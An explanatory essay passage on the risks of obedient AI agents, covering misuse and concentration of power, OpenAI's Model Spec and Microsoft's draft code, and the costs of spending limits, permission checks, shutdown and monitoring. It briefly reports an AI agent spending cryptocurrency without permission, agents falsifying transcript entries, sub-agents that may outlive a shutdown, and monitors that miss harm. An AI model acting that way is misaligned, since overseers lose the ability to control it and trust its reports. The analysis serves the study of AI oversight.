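A machine that understood its owner perfectly and stopped as soon as the owner told it to would work as well for a swindler as for anyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki note that harmful use may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

At present, large crimes need many people, and people refuse, demand a share or go to the police. Suppose a plot needs 500 participants, each with an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is less than 1 percent. If machines do most of the work and only five people know, that chance rises to about 95 percent. A government could likewise use machines to do something its own officials would refuse to carry out.

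Obedient machines could also concentrate wealth lawfully. If an owner started with 1 percent of the world's capital and used self-replicating factories to increase it by 30 percent a year, while everybody else's capital grew by 3 percent, the owner would have half of the world's capital in just under 20 years, even if the machines never improved. This assumes that nobody else can buy similar machines and that no government taxes or breaks up the business. If everybody can buy them, competition passes most of the gains to customers, as with the phone stands.

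Political influence is at stake as well as wealth, because people who can withhold their work have some say in how a country treats them, and they would lose that say if machines did the work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people could lose influence through gradual dependence, without any sudden disaster, though handing over work is not a permanent loss as long as people can still take it back. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few", though OpenAI is one of the few companies in a position to concentrate them.

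The main attraction for attackers is cheap labour. Suppose a scam works on one person in 10,000 and takes $500 from each victim. If human callers cost $5 per attempt, each success costs $50,000 and the scam loses money. If a machine makes each attempt for one cent, each success costs $100 and the scam is profitable. Skilled attacks may get cheaper in the same way. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own agents soon. People who run an open model on their own computers can retrain it to ignore its developer's rules. Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do, but someone still has to fix them.

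### How OpenAI and Microsoft want models to treat orders

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the spec is based on faithfulness to human intent, which doesn't mean literal obedience. The model should work out what OpenAI, the developer and the user want and value, and use judgment where it can't be sure. For example, when it helps a user compare job offers, it may assume the user still wants the predictable hours they once mentioned, but it should state the assumption so the user can correct it.

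Guessing at intentions is also dangerous, because a machine that decides what its owner "really" wants can justify almost anything. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's guidance on this problem. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. It should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it shouldn't get around a prohibition by having another agent take the forbidden step. It should also treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a test.

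Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which Suleyman's division published in September, puts more weight on control. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) says the code takes priority, followed by the policies of the business that operates the model, then the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the rules on human control or the absolute bans, which cover areas such as weapons, offensive hacking and mass manipulation. A model should fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

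Under Microsoft's rule, the kettle seller would finish the year without a profit if fake reviews were the only way to make one. Under OpenAI's approach, it would check with the owner whenever it doubted that the owner would approve on reflection. But both documents only state aims. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Microsoft has not yet trained any models on its code. The model that spent the cryptocurrency had already raised the question of permission, so a clearer rule might not have stopped it.

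### What the safeguards cost

*Limits on scope and spending* work best when they don't depend on the model's cooperation. A bank card with a $500 limit blocks a larger purchase even if the machine attempts one. But limits also rule out some good opportunities. If kettles cost $12 each in small lots but $8 each in lots of 500, a machine that can't spend $4,000 at once pays 50% more for each one. A machine allowed to run only a gift shop can't switch to another business if it finds that gift shops lose money in that area. Limits on software are also harder to enforce than limits on a card. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

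Asking before acting uses up people's time. If a machine running a shop makes 400 decisions a day and asks the owner about one in twenty, the owner has 20 questions to answer, which take an hour at three minutes each. Somebody with a thousand such shops would need 125 full-time employees to answer the questions, and tired employees tend to click "yes". Asking less often saves time but relies on the machine to recognise which decisions matter. OpenAI also lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling side effects, which thezvi regrets.

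*Accepting shutdown* has little downside while the machine is working as its owner wishes, but a shutdown at a bad moment, such as halfway through a hundred deliveries, can be disruptive. Shutdown can also fail even if the machine doesn't resist. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* warns that a system may have created other agents to help it, and that these may not be told when people shut down the original. A reliable off switch therefore has to reach those agents too, which means limiting how freely the machine can delegate.

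*Monitoring* lets people catch what the other safeguards miss. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but may miss problems or flag legitimate work. When harmful actions are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 100 in a million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, it raises more than a hundred false alarms for every harmful action it catches. Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale.

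Competition makes these safeguards harder to keep, just as Gwern expected it to turn tools into agents. An owner who removes them keeps the extra profit, while customers and strangers bear most of the risk. Cautious owners may therefore drop their safeguards unless the law or the model's developer imposes the same limits on everyone.
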